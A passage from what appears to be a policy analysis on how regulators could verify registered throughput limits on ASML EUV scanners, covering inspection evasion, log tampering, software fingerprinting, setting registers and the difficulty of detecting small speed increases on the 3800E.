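An operator could run a scanner at its registered speed during an inspection and use software to return it to a faster setting an hour later, so occasional visits would prove little. Continuous logs would be better, but the scanner's software writes them, so whoever altered the speed might alter the logs too. The wafer track could provide a separate count, since it handles the same wafers and has its own clock.

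Regulators could also test each new software version before ASML released it. They would run it on a reference scanner of every model, measure the throughput at two doses, and approve it if neither figure had risen. Inspectors could then use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software's files, to confirm that a factory's scanners ran the approved version. With four production models, this would take far less work than judging each installation separately.

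A fingerprint of the program would miss changes to the scanner's settings. Engineers may be able to raise the source's power or shorten a pause between movements this way, without installing new code. The register would also need to include the settings that affect speed, and ASML would have to identify them.

Small increases would remain the hardest to prove. The step from 220 to 230 wafers per hour on the 3800E saves less than a second per wafer, and a loss of about 8 per cent of the collector's reflectivity would hide the whole gain. Inspectors could miss it if they checked only after the collector had worn. A step of that size across 57 scanners would add as much capacity as two or three new machines.
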